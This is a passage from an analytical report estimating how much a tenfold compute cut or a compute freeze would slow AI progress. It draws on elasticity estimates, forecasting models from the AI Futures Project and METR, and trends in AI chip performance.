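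The real cut in compute can be smaller than the official one. The AI Futures Project proposes leaving 5 per cent of compute for improving capabilities, but it assumes that the safety research in the proposal would advance capabilities as much as another 5 per cent would. For a company that had used 83 per cent of its compute for R&D, the effective cut would then be about 8-fold instead of 17-fold. On frozen hardware, the example formula gives a slowdown factor of about 5 for the 8-fold cut and about 9 for the 17-fold cut.

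### What researchers expect from less compute

The fall in research effort, f, depends on how heavily software progress relies on compute. That reliance is hard to measure from history. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* notes that compute and AI's time horizon both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. We therefore can't tell from that period what would happen to one if the other suddenly fell.

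The model behind the sixfold estimate therefore takes its elasticity of software progress to experiment compute from a poll of AI researchers. The poll, conducted for *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the AI Futures Project, implies an elasticity of about 0.43, so a tenfold cut in compute would reduce research effort 2.7-fold. The respondents know the work well, but few can have seen a large laboratory lose nine tenths of its chips.

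A rough estimate made for a discussion of export controls distinguishes between human and automated researchers. With the same human researchers and a fifth of the compute, algorithmic progress would go about half as fast. An elasticity of 0.5 implies a slowdown by a factor of 2.2, the square root of 5, and the survey elasticity of 0.43 implies a factor of almost exactly 2.

With fully automated researchers, the same cut would slow progress about 3.5-fold, because there would be fewer researchers as well as fewer experiments. Losing four fifths of the researchers does less damage than making every researcher five times slower, since large groups duplicate work and wait for each other. The forecaster therefore assigns an elasticity of 0.25 to the number of parallel researchers and 0.5 to experiment compute. These sum to 0.75, and 5^0.75 is about 3.3, which the forecaster rounds up to 3.5 because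 experiments may matter more once AI does all the research. The slowdown would be smaller if the main limit on progress were data from outside the company, but the forecaster doubts this matters much.

At an elasticity of 0.75, a tenfold cut reduces research effort 5.6-fold. With b = 1.7, that gives a slowdown factor of about 8, at the top of the AI Futures Project's interval. The two approaches treat automated labour differently. In the AI Futures Project's model, adding more automated researchers eventually brings little benefit because they all wait for experiments, so losing some of them also slows research little. In the export-control estimate, a given percentage change in the number of automated researchers has the same percentage effect on research effort however many there are.

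Other guesses are much lower. One critic of the economic research on this question suggests that doubling Anthropic's compute would raise its output 1.18-fold, while doubling its researchers would raise it 1.5-fold. The compute figure implies an elasticity of 0.24, so a tenfold cut would reduce research effort 1.7-fold. Informed guesses about the compute elasticity when humans do the research thus range from about 0.24 to 0.5.

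### How much compute did past discoveries use?

Another approach is to look at how much compute researchers used to develop the algorithms in today's models. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two openly documented model families, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Pretraining is the initial and usually largest stage of training a language model. For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total number of operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

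The amounts of compute were often small. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single eight-chip machine with less than a tenth of the processing speed of one H100. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training, because they compute the same mathematical result more efficiently. Some of these nine still required many chips. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many processors, used hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

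Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have fit under a compute limit. A cap at the total compute used to train the 2019 model GPT-2 would have excluded only about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This does not contradict the factor of six, because the two results concern different questions.

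Barnett's caps are far tighter than a tenfold cut. A developer with a supercomputer the size of Colossus, which has about 200,000 H100-equivalents, would still have about 20,000 after the cut, 2,500 times the eight-chip cap. It could repeat every experiment in the catalogue that is known to have used modest hardware, but it could run fewer experiments at once. On Barnett's trend, the median innovation in 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s, so the developer could run 20 experiments of that size at once instead of 200. How much this slows research depends on how well researchers can guess which 20 of the 200 are worth running.

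We can't answer that question from the catalogue, because it records only successes. The papers rarely report failed experiments, early exploration or the later tests that show whether a method still works in larger models, so developers used more compute on these innovations than Barnett counted. But researchers with less compute can run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and keep their hardware running for longer, so the totals don't show the minimum compute needed either. Barnett also excludes internal research at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and all work on later stages of training, including reinforcement learning.

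The amount of compute behind each innovation has been rising. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of training, Barnett finds that total operations grew 2.53-fold a year (95 per cent interval: 1.86 to 3.38), while hardware speed grew 2.14-fold. Performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold, so cheaper chips don't explain the whole increase. It may be because the easy discoveries are gone and new ones require larger experiments, or because researchers use more chips when they have them. If the first explanation is right, a tenfold cut will slow future progress more than we would estimate from the historical record.

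### Algorithms that only pay off at scale

Counting innovations gives each one the same weight, although a few account for most of the gains. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) measures how much compute each algorithm saves and examines whether the saving depends on scale. The paper calls an algorithm compute-independent if it helps by a similar factor at small and large scale, and compute-dependent if it helps little or not at all at small scale but a lot at large scale.

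The largest gains in their survey are compute-dependent. They estimate that the transformer reduced the compute needed for machine translation 20- to 50-fold. Mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each piece of text, train about seven times as efficiently. Sparse attention, which compares fewer pairs of words in long texts, gives a gain of about five- to sevenfold. Three compute-independent methods (layer normalisation, rotary position embeddings and FlashAttention) together gave a gain of up to 3.5-fold in their own tests on small language models.

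*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 per cent of the cumulative gain from better algorithms. If so, a cut to compute would slow software progress much more than Barnett's count implies. Josephson's analysis treats the transformer as the most important compute-dependent advance, while Barnett's places it among the discoveries that needed the least compute.

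Both can be right, because finding an algorithm and benefiting from it need different amounts of compute. Sanderson and colleagues classify an algorithm by where its main benefits appear, but note that researchers may first find it in small experiments. A developer with little compute risks testing a good idea at small scale and rejecting it. Multi-query attention, a way to save memory, had no obvious advantage when researchers first tested it on small models in 2019. It became valuable once models grew large enough for memory to be a serious constraint.

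Tom Davidson, who wrote the Full Takeoff Model, objects that researchers may be able to predict large-scale results from small experiments. He notes that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though researchers now run fewer experiments at the largest scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of H100s, which is enough to reveal many effects of scale. This reply is consistent with the growth in Barnett's data. If it is right, a single tenfold cut might not be very harmful, since a tenth of a leading laboratory's compute is still a great deal.

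After a tenfold compute cut, developers would likewise keep most of the gain from algorithms they already use. Sanderson and colleagues, for example, place the main benefits of mixture-of-experts models above roughly 10^23 FLOP. The largest training runs of 2024 used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so a tenfold cut would still leave them at about 300 times that level. The loss would fall mainly on methods that only begin to work near or beyond today's largest scale.

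The experiments give the distinction only limited support. The larger of the team's two test models had about 165 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the 671 billion in DeepSeek-V3. At that scale the compute-dependent methods had only caught up with the baseline, so the tests show that these methods improve with size but don't show the large gains. Those gains and the 99 per cent figure come from the literature survey, where the transformer and its derivatives dominate.

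DeepSeek-V3 is the closest thing to a real example of a developer with restricted compute. DeepSeek trained it in about 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, while Meta used about 31 million hours on faster H100s for a Llama 3.1 model with similar or worse performance. Some observers doubt DeepSeek's figures, and Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between the models complicate the comparison. Still, the example suggests that one developer can make up for an elevenfold difference in training compute.

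The whole world might not be able to do the same, because DeepSeek relied partly on discoveries that others had published. DeepSeek had developed only five of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, and its true share may be lower because companies tend to cite their own work. If governments cut compute for every developer, nobody could borrow from an unrestricted competitor. The derivation of the factor of six assumes that a developer depends on its own research, so it fits a worldwide cut better than a cut to one company.

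### Can labour replace experiments?

A developer that loses compute could hire more researchers, or ask its existing ones to plan experiments more carefully. Economists measure how well this works with the elasticity of substitution, which is how far companies shift from one input to another when relative prices change. An elasticity of 2 means that if labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, companies raise the ratio of compute to labour by 2 per cent. At 0, they always use the two in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. Below 1, a compute shortage becomes increasingly damaging as it worsens.

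One pair of estimates uses spending and staff data from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024. The results depend almost entirely on how the analysis defines the compute input:

- If research depends on the total amount of experiment compute, the elasticity of substitution is 2.58. Compute became cheaper relative to wages, and companies didn't respond by spending a larger share of their research budgets on staff. This suggests that labour and compute are good substitutes.
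- If research depends on the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models, the elasticity is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Experiments of this kind became more expensive as models grew, and companies spent a larger share of their budgets on them. This suggests that labour can't replace them.

The analysts prefer the second version and conclude that compute could seriously limit an intelligence explosion, but they don't give the result much weight. They had no direct data on research compute for most companies and years, so they applied OpenAI's 2024 ratio of research to training compute to every company in every year. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, so the estimate that relies on this number could be badly wrong.

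Another problem with inferring usefulness from spending is that the method assumes each company chooses the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for the amount of research it wants. OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. If more researchers would have helped far more per dollar than more compute, as the critic with the low elasticity of 0.24 suspects at Anthropic, that assumption is wrong. Companies may be unable to train new staff quickly, or they may be buying chips early because they expect to need them later.

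The table below applies the formula to a tenfold cut, using two values of b, to show how much these disagreements matter. For the substitution estimate of 2.58, the calculation assumes that one per cent less compute currently reduces research effort by 0.4 per cent.

| Assumption about research | Fall in research effort (f) | Slowdown factor if b = 0.5 | Slowdown factor if b = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
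| Research needs no compute | none | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Labour replaces compute easily (substitution of 2.58) | 1.8× | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| Elasticity of 0.4, as in the worked example | 2.5× | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Elasticity of 0.5, with human researchers | 3.2× | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| Elasticity of 0.75, with automated researchers | 5.6× | 6.8 | 8.1 |
| Labour cannot replace compute at all | 10× | 10 | 10 |

A tenfold compute cut slows AI more than twofold even if research needs no compute. A developer still has to train models to benefit from its discoveries, and with a tenth of the compute it needs better algorithms to get the same result. Even if Barnett's findings are entirely right about how little compute researchers need to make discoveries, the cut would still slow AI two- to fourfold without hardware progress.

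A tenfold compute cut would slow AI by a factor near ten only if experiments are irreplaceable or new ideas become extremely hard to find. Research on substitution can't yet rule out the first possibility. The AI Futures Project lists as an open question how much software progress would slow if governments limited only large experiments. An answer would help to choose between the rows of the table, and a better measurement of current software progress would help to choose between the columns.

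## How long is the delay if compute would otherwise have kept growing on trend?

The factor of six for a tenfold cut compares two scenarios in which hardware is frozen, so it leaves out any delay from the freeze itself. If developers would otherwise have kept adding chips, a freeze alone can delay AI by years. The length of that delay depends mainly on when the freeze begins and how fast compute would have grown without it.

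### Freezing compute in 2027 or 2029

In 2026 a forecaster used the model from *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* to simulate two freezes in compute. Both runs used the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, who works at the AI Futures Project. In each run, compute for experiments and training follows its expected path until the freeze begins, then stays constant.

| | No limit | Freeze from start of 2027 | Freeze from start of 2029 |
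|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) arrives | early 2030 | 2039 | March 2031 |
| Time from AC to ASI | 1.33 years | well over 5 years | about 4 years |
| ASI arrives | mid-2031 | 2044 or later | early 2035 |
| Delay to AC | | about 9 years | about 1 year |
| Delay to ASI | | more than 12 years | almost 4 years |

Starting the freeze two years later shrinks the delay to an AC from nine years to one. Measured from the start of each freeze, the slowdown factor is about 4 for the 2027 freeze and 1.8 for the 2029 freeze. The later freeze delays ASI more than it delays an AC, because the period between the two milestones takes three times as long as it would without a limit.

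The forecaster thinks that threefold figure is at least a slight underestimate because the model leaves out automated hardware research. If AI improved chips after an AC was developed, the unrestricted developer would reach ASI sooner than the table shows, while the frozen developer couldn't buy the better chips.

### What a freeze takes away

A freeze leaves every installed chip running, so a developer can run as many experiments and train its models as fast the day after it begins as the day before. The developer loses only the chips it would have added later, so the loss starts at zero and grows.

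In the model, experiment compute currently grows about threefold a year, slowing to twofold by 2030. If growth averages 2.5-fold a year, then by the time the unrestricted developer reaches an AC, it has 19 times as much experiment compute as a developer frozen in 2027 and three times as much as one frozen in 2029. The developer frozen in 2029 has about six times as much compute as the one frozen in 2027 for as long as the freeze lasts, and it has had two more years of software progress.

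In the toy model, a freeze doubles the remaining time no matter when it starts, because software improves at the same speed with or without new chips. In the AI Futures Project's model, software improvement slows gradually after a freeze. A developer close to the milestone reaches it while software is still improving at nearly its old speed, but one further away has to make much of its progress after software improvement has slowed.

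### How much growth in research effort comes from compute?

The forecaster also worked out by hand why the 2027 freeze slows progress about fourfold. The calculation starts with how much compute and labour each add to research effort:

1. Tenfold more experiment compute raises research effort 2.5-fold, an elasticity of about 0.4. Compute that grows two- to threefold a year therefore raises research effort 1.3- to 1.55-fold a year.
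2. A hundredfold increase in people writing code in parallel raises research effort about twofold. The forecaster increases this to threefold to allow for additional researchers, which gives an elasticity of about 0.24.
3. Human labour currently doubles each year, and the model expects this to slow to 1.5-fold. With an elasticity of 0.24, labour raises research effort only 1.1- to 1.2-fold a year.

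With 1.4 for compute and 1.15 for labour, the share of growth that comes from compute is

ln 1.4 / (ln 1.4 + ln 1.15) ≈ 0.7.

About 70 per cent of the growth in research effort thus comes from compute. This share doesn't depend much on the adjustment for additional researchers. Without that adjustment, and with today's growth rates, it would be about 80 per cent.

A freeze removes this 70 per cent, so research effort grows at only 30 per cent of its old rate. Software eventually slows to 30 per cent of its old rate too, since steady software progress requires steadily growing effort. The equation for software progress behind the sixfold estimate shows how long this takes. If research effort grew at a continuous rate r before the freeze, the speed of software progress after t years, as a fraction of its old speed, is

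0.3 / (1 − 0.7 × e^(−0.3rt)).

With the figures above, research effort grows by a factor of 1.61 a year and r is about 0.48. Software then improves at 76 per cent of its old speed after one year, 55 per cent after three, 46 per cent after five and 34 per cent after twelve. Over the first twelve years, its average speed is just under half the old one.

In the toy model, training compute and software each contribute half of AI progress. The freeze removes the contribution from growth in training compute and halves the contribution from software, so progress continues at about a quarter of its old speed. This agrees with the full run, where the wait for an AC grows about fourfold, from about three years to twelve.

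For the 2029 freeze, the same shortcut gives a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 in the full run. Software progress averages 77 per cent of its old speed over the 2.2 years to an AC, so the two results would match if software contributed about 70 per cent of progress by then. That is plausible, since compute growth is slowing by 2029 and software accounts for most progress towards general AI in most simulations with *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*.

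The hand calculation leaves out AI's contribution to research. AI that writes more of the code adds labour without new chips, so a freeze causes less delay. But programmers, human or automated, need compute to test their ideas. In the model, extra coding labour alone can raise research effort at most 15-fold. The forecaster thinks these effects roughly cancel out.

Informal guesses vary more. One participant in the same discussion also estimated that AI progress would fall to a quarter of its old speed, assuming that about half of algorithmic progress depends on growing hardware. Another guessed that stopping chip production worldwide would slow AI by a factor of only 1.3 to 3, but gave no calculation.

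### Newer forecasts shorten the delay from a 2027 freeze

The unrestricted AC date of 2030 is already outdated. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for an AC had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. If that forecast is right, a freeze at the start of 2027 would begin only 1.5 years before an AC. This resembles the 2029 run, where the freeze begins 1.2 years before an AC, so the delay would probably be closer to one or two years than to nine. A freeze at the start of 2029 would come too late to delay an AC, though it could still delay ASI.

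A later update from the AI Futures Project shortened the forecasts slightly. The model now simulates the leading developer's training run and, like the sixfold estimate, treats training as a flow. This change somewhat slows progress after an AC even without a compute limit, and it would probably also lengthen the delay from a freeze.

The update also makes all of the unrestricted forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible. Some of the forecasters had already assumed this, but the documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention. If the baseline already allowed for some regulation, the delay from a new limit would look too short.

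The compute projections haven't changed since December 2025, although one forecaster now expects more investment in AI than he did then. If baseline compute grew faster than projected, AC would arrive earlier without a freeze, and a freeze would withhold more compute.

### When compute growth slows without stopping

Compute growth can also slow gradually, because a cap rises each year or because investors run out of money. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* derives a simple rule for this case. The derivation assumes that AI's time horizon, Y, depends on training compute, C, multiplied by software efficiency, A:

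Y = F(A × C).

F can be any smooth function. If γ is the elasticity of the time horizon to training compute, then

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A).

In the paper's equation for research, the growth rate of software efficiency settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. If developers keep dividing R&D compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, both uses grow at the same rate as the total, g. This gives

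growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon and R&D compute each grew at a roughly constant rate, so γ must also have been roughly constant. If γ stays constant, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving the second halves the first.

The paper estimates γ at about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long if the algorithms stay the same. It also cites an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. Together, these estimates imply that the time horizon grows about 0.9 times as fast as compute. This fits the data, in which the two trends have nearly the same slope.

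### Testing the rule on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant and the algorithms are fixed, a graph of time horizon against training compute is a straight line with both axes logarithmic. The paper tests this on two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ greatly in training compute but use nearly the same algorithms.

Most of the time horizons are estimates from scores on other benchmarks. The team also tested the Llama models directly on the tasks behind the original time-horizon trend, though less carefully than usual. It fitted one shared slope to 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6 per cent of the variation left after accounting for those starting levels (the partial R²).

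The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained Llama models of every size on the same text, so the ratio of data to model size varied. The paper therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the minimum needed to reach the same prediction error with an efficient mix of the two. This raised R² to 0.949.

The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, but only two model families. It also tests only half of the rule, because the algorithms stay the same within each family. The comparison therefore can't show whether software progress slows in proportion to experiment compute, which is what most of the disagreement about compute limits concerns.

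### Delays from OpenAI's projected slowdown

The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections to 2030 and assumes that compute then keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate. Compared with the old trend, AI that completes one-month tasks arrives four years later at 50 per cent reliability and seven years later at 80 per cent. AI that completes one-week tasks at 50 per cent reliability arrives only two years later.

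Performance per dollar improves at its 2018–2025 rate in both scenarios, so the whole delay comes from slower growth in spending. In reality, lower spending could also slow chip research, which would lengthen the delay. AI could instead speed up chip progress, but the paper's fixed rate excludes this.

The paper's equation for research also rules out a software-only intelligence explosion by assumption, so its forecasts would stop holding if one began. This limitation matters most for the late milestones, which have the longest delays.

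Including human labour changes the result very little. If labour grows about 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's staff has, halving compute growth would reduce growth in the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50. By the same arithmetic, a complete freeze in compute would eventually reduce that growth by about 90 per cent. In the AI Futures Project's model, progress continues at about a quarter of its old speed over the first twelve years, partly because software progress takes so long to slow down.

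*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* leaves out that lag, arguing that compute is growing so quickly that software adjusts to a change in compute growth within months. With the elasticities from the freeze calculation, half of the adjustment would take about a year and a half at today's growth rates, and almost five years after a freeze. If those elasticities are right, the paper's delays are too long for milestones that come soon after the slowdown begins.

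The flattening at the top of the Llama and Qwen data suggests a longer delay. If the benefit of extra compute declines with scale, the paper's estimate of the delay to one-week tasks rises from two years to seven, because each further milestone requires more compute. The estimated delay is therefore very sensitive to this flattening, which the test can barely detect.

### How long can the old trend last?

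Measuring the delay against a trend requires forecasting how compute would grow without the limit, and researchers disagree about that too. Epoch AI expects growth to slow because larger projects take longer to build. Renting chips takes almost no time, buying tens of thousands of them takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using its results.

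In 2025 OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, which was growing about 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but allowing for longer lead times, Epoch AI expects it around 2035. The dollar value of compute would then grow about 1.5-fold a year on average over the decade. If chips also delivered 1.4 times as much performance per dollar each year, computing power would grow about 2.1-fold a year.

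The slowdown might not show up in training runs immediately. Developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by using a larger share of their chips for training. Anyone who looked only at the largest training runs would then overestimate how fast total compute was growing.

Epoch AI also gives reasons why the effect could be smaller. xAI built the Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is typical, and a government could pay to speed up construction. Investors might also learn to predict the returns from a larger model before anyone deploys it, and then they wouldn't have to wait for each project to finish. Epoch AI thinks an extra four months for each tenfold increase is plausible, but still expects a slowdown.

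### Growth after 2028

Nesov expects the compute of a frontier training system to grow 3.55-fold a year until about 2028, and then only 1.4-fold a year once spending levels off. The commenter who preferred 1.56-fold for the later period agreed about the growth rate before 2028. By 2045, compute would be about 300 times the 2028 level at 1.4-fold growth and 1,900 times at 1.56-fold.

The commenter suggested that Nesov's figure ignored profit margins. If demand stopped growing, chip companies would have to lower their prices, and developers would get more compute for the same money. Nesov replied that margins account for at most about 60 per cent of the cost of a training system. Removing them would shorten the 22.5 years needed for another 2,000-fold increase by 2.8 years. Lower margins also help only once, so they can't permanently raise the growth rate.

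Nesov then reconsidered the assumption of constant spending. The largest technology companies of 2025 could afford to invest about three to four times as much a year, after inflation, as went into the largest projects of the dot-com boom around 2000. If the largest AI companies of 2050 can similarly invest $420 billion a year, three times the $140 billion that Nesov expects for the largest projects of the late 2020s, and they put two years of investment into one system, that system could cost $840 billion. The sixfold increase in spending would bring the 2,000-fold growth in compute forward by about five years, to 2045.

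Both participants then agreed that compute could plausibly grow about 1.55-fold a year from 2028 to 2045. Nesov's estimate combines 1.1-fold growth in investment with 1.4-fold growth in performance per dollar, while the commenter kept the original figures for chip production and efficiency. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate forecasts, because Nesov revised the spending assumption during the discussion. The projection applies only if AI produces no transformative advances before 2045, which Nesov doesn't particularly expect.

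Nesov also expects uneven growth, with a crash in AI investment in the early 2030s followed by a faster recovery from a lower level. A freeze that began during such a crash would withhold little compute at first, and most of its effect would come during the recovery.

On the original trend, the time horizon doubled every seven months. If it grows in proportion to compute, a fall in compute growth from 3.55-fold to 1.55-fold a year would lengthen the doubling time to about 20 months, and a fall to 1.4-fold would lengthen it to about 26 months.

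### Compute in METR's simpler model

Another growth path comes from METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note that Thomas Kwa published in February 2026. METR is a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. The model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. Its central equation is

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β).

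Here S is software efficiency, L is human labour, C is compute and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can automate. People work only on the remaining tasks, so if AI automates half the tasks, the human labour on each remaining task doubles. The automated fraction rises with effective compute, C × S, but never reaches 100 per cent.

The modeller sets compute in advance as an input. It grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and its yearly growth then declines from twofold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. The table below shows how much compute would grow between the start of 2029 and the start of 2035 on each path. A freeze in 2029 would have withheld that growth by 2035.

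| Path without a limit | Growth per year after 2028 | Growth from 2029 to 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Nesov's trend to 2028 continues | 3.55× | 2,000× |
| AI Futures Project, if growth stays at its 2030 rate | 2× | 64× |
| METR, with twofold growth in 2029 | 2×, slowly declining | about 55× |
| Nesov and the commenter's shared figure | 1.55× | 14× |
| Better chips alone, at constant spending | 1.4× | 7.5× |

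The paths describe slightly different kinds of compute, such as experiment compute and the size of a single training system, but that explains only a small part of the gap between them. A freeze that prevents a 64-fold increase in compute by 2035 causes a much longer delay than one that prevents a 7.5-fold increase.

On its declining path, METR still finds a median date of 2032 for AI that automates 99 per cent of AI research. When METR varies the other parameters in its sensitivity analysis, the relative importance of labour and compute has little effect on the date. This is because both inputs are growing quickly, labour through automation and compute through new chips. The finding wouldn't hold under a freeze, which would stop compute from growing.

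The equation also shows what would happen under a permanent freeze. As automation approaches 100 per cent, the growth rate of software would settle at

α × (growth of human labour) / (β − αv),

where v measures how quickly better AI automates more tasks. With the midpoints of METR's ranges and labour growing 10 per cent a year, software efficiency would eventually improve by about 3.5 per cent a year, compared with fivefold in early 2026. The model is deliberately conservative, since people always remain necessary for some tasks. If AI could take over those tasks too, software would improve faster on frozen hardware.

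## How fast do AI chips improve, and how much can AI speed that up?

If spending on AI levels off, compute will grow only through better chips, at a rate Nesov puts at about 1.4-fold a year. How much AI could raise that rate depends on which part of chip-making it speeds up. Companies such as Nvidia and Google design the circuits. TSMC in Taiwan then manufactures nearly all leading AI chips, using memory from three other companies and machines from suppliers such as ASML in the Netherlands.

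Grunewald and Phenicie, in *How AI Chips Are Made*, cite an estimate that better chips account for about 27 per cent of the recent growth in training compute, larger numbers of chips for 40 per cent, and longer training runs for 33 per cent.

### Growth per chip, per dollar and per watt

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. Pilz and colleagues find the same rate in leading supercomputers but cite only 1.38-fold a year for AI chips in general, probably because the largest systems use the best chips available. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found growth of 1.62-fold a year across 102 Nvidia chips released since 2007.

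| Measure | Growth per year | Chips and period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per chip | 1.6× | Leading supercomputers, 2019–2025 | Pilz and colleagues |
| Per chip | 1.62× | Nvidia data-centre chips, 2007–2025 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Per dollar | 1.49× | Average purchase, 2023–2025 | Epoch AI |
| Per dollar | 1.41× | Nvidia data-centre chips at launch prices, 2007–2025 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
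| Per dollar | about 1.3× | Leading supercomputers, 2019–2025 | Calculated from Pilz and colleagues |
| Per watt | 1.4× | Leading chips | Rahman |
| Per watt | 1.34× | Leading supercomputers, including cooling | Pilz and colleagues |

The long Nvidia trend includes two gains that can't happen again. The first is the switch from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use 32-bit performance for the earlier years. The second came in 2017, when Nvidia added tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in one step, and 16-bit performance jumped.

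Shorter number formats can make progress look even faster, because halving the bits in each number roughly doubles the operations a chip performs per second. The growth of 138 per cent a year in "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, comes from comparing 16-bit performance in 2016 with 4-bit performance in 2024. Epoch AI's figure of 1.49-fold per dollar adjusts for format length by multiplying operations by the number of bits in each. Epoch AI thinks developers have made most of the easy gains from shorter formats, and there is little room to go below 4 bits.

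None of the figures in the table measures memory. In the Nvidia data, the speed at which chips fetch numbers from memory grew only 23 per cent a year, so a chip has to do more and more calculations with each number it fetches to stay busy. But some recent systems have improved faster than peak performance suggests. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute grew 2.6-fold. The agent index includes memory and communication between chips. If automated researchers resemble those agents, a forecast based on FLOP per second would have underestimated how many the new chips could run.

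Figures for speed per watt use a chip's rated power, usually about two thirds of its maximum draw, and a peak speed it can sustain only briefly before overheating. The figures from Pilz and colleagues include the power for cooling and other equipment, but that equipment improved slowly, so most of the gain came from the chips.

AI chip prices include the chip designer's profit. Epoch AI estimates that the components in four large designers' AI chips cost about $53 billion in 2025. Its sales data imply that buyers paid about $196 billion for AI chips that year, or 3.7 times as much, though the two figures don't cover exactly the same companies.

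Romeo Dean, who posts on LessWrong as romeo, expects falling margins at Nvidia to give buyers a one-time fourfold gain in performance per dollar by 2045 if nobody builds artificial general intelligence before then. That would take up nearly the whole gap between Nvidia's prices and its component costs, and Nvidia also pays for research out of that gap. With cheaper manufacturing and 1.25-fold annual growth in performance per area included, Dean estimates that performance per dollar will grow about 1.4-fold a year. If margins fall less than he expects, the rate would be somewhat lower.

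### Denser transistors or better designs?

Performance per area most cleanly separates the designer's contribution from the manufacturer's. Manufacturers fit more transistors, the tiny switches that make up a circuit, into each square millimetre, while designers get more operations out of each transistor. Dean splits the yearly 1.35-fold gain into about 1.25-fold from density and 1.1-fold from design. This is one forecaster's estimate from a forum comment, but we can check it against the specifications of Nvidia's chips.

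The table below uses peak 16-bit performance without sparsity, a feature that doubles a chip's rated speed if half the numbers are zero. Readly (2024) gives the areas of the A100 and H100, and NVIDIA gives the transistor count of its Blackwell chips, which include the B200. The B200 has two pieces of silicon, each about as large as lithography machines can print. The calculation uses an assumed area of 800 square millimetres for each.

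| Chip | Launch | Transistors (billion) | Area (mm²) | Trillion operations per second | Million transistors per mm² | Trillion operations per second per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 21.1 | 815 | 125 | 26 | 5.9 |
| A100 | 2020 | 54.2 | 826 | 312 | 66 | 5.8 |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 | 814 | 989 | 98 | 12.4 |
| B200 | 2024 | 208 | about 1,600 | 2,250 | 130 | 10.8 |

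From the V100 to the B200, transistor density grew by a factor of 1.26 a year and operations per transistor by 1.09 a year, so performance per area grew by a factor of 1.37 a year. All three rates are close to Dean's.

But the split depends heavily on the starting year. The P100 of 2016 had almost the same density as the V100 but no tensor cores, so it performed far fewer operations per transistor. If the comparison starts with the P100, design contributes 1.29-fold a year and density only 1.23-fold. Design would also be the larger part if it included shorter number formats, since moving from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers contributed another 1.22-fold a year between the V100 and the B200. Dean's split fits a period with no new idea as important as tensor cores, if number formats are held constant.

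*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) attributes more of the improvement to chip design, reporting that operations per transistor doubled from the V100 to the A100 and again from the A100 to the H100. However, it appears to use ratings with sparsity for the A100 and H100 but not for the V100. Without sparsity, the A100 performed no more operations per transistor than the V100.

Transistor density also improves in steps, which depend on the manufacturing processes that factories can offer. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* reports that Blackwell uses the same class of process as the H100, so each piece of silicon held only about 30 per cent more transistors. SemiAnalysis attributes this to problems with TSMC's first 3-nanometre process and notes that Nvidia doubled the amount of silicon instead. Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, uses a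 later 3-nanometre process. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors* reports that it has 62 per cent more transistors than Blackwell, again on two pieces of silicon. If these pieces are the same size as Blackwell's, density has grown about 1.27-fold a year since 2024.

### Which kind of automation would help most?

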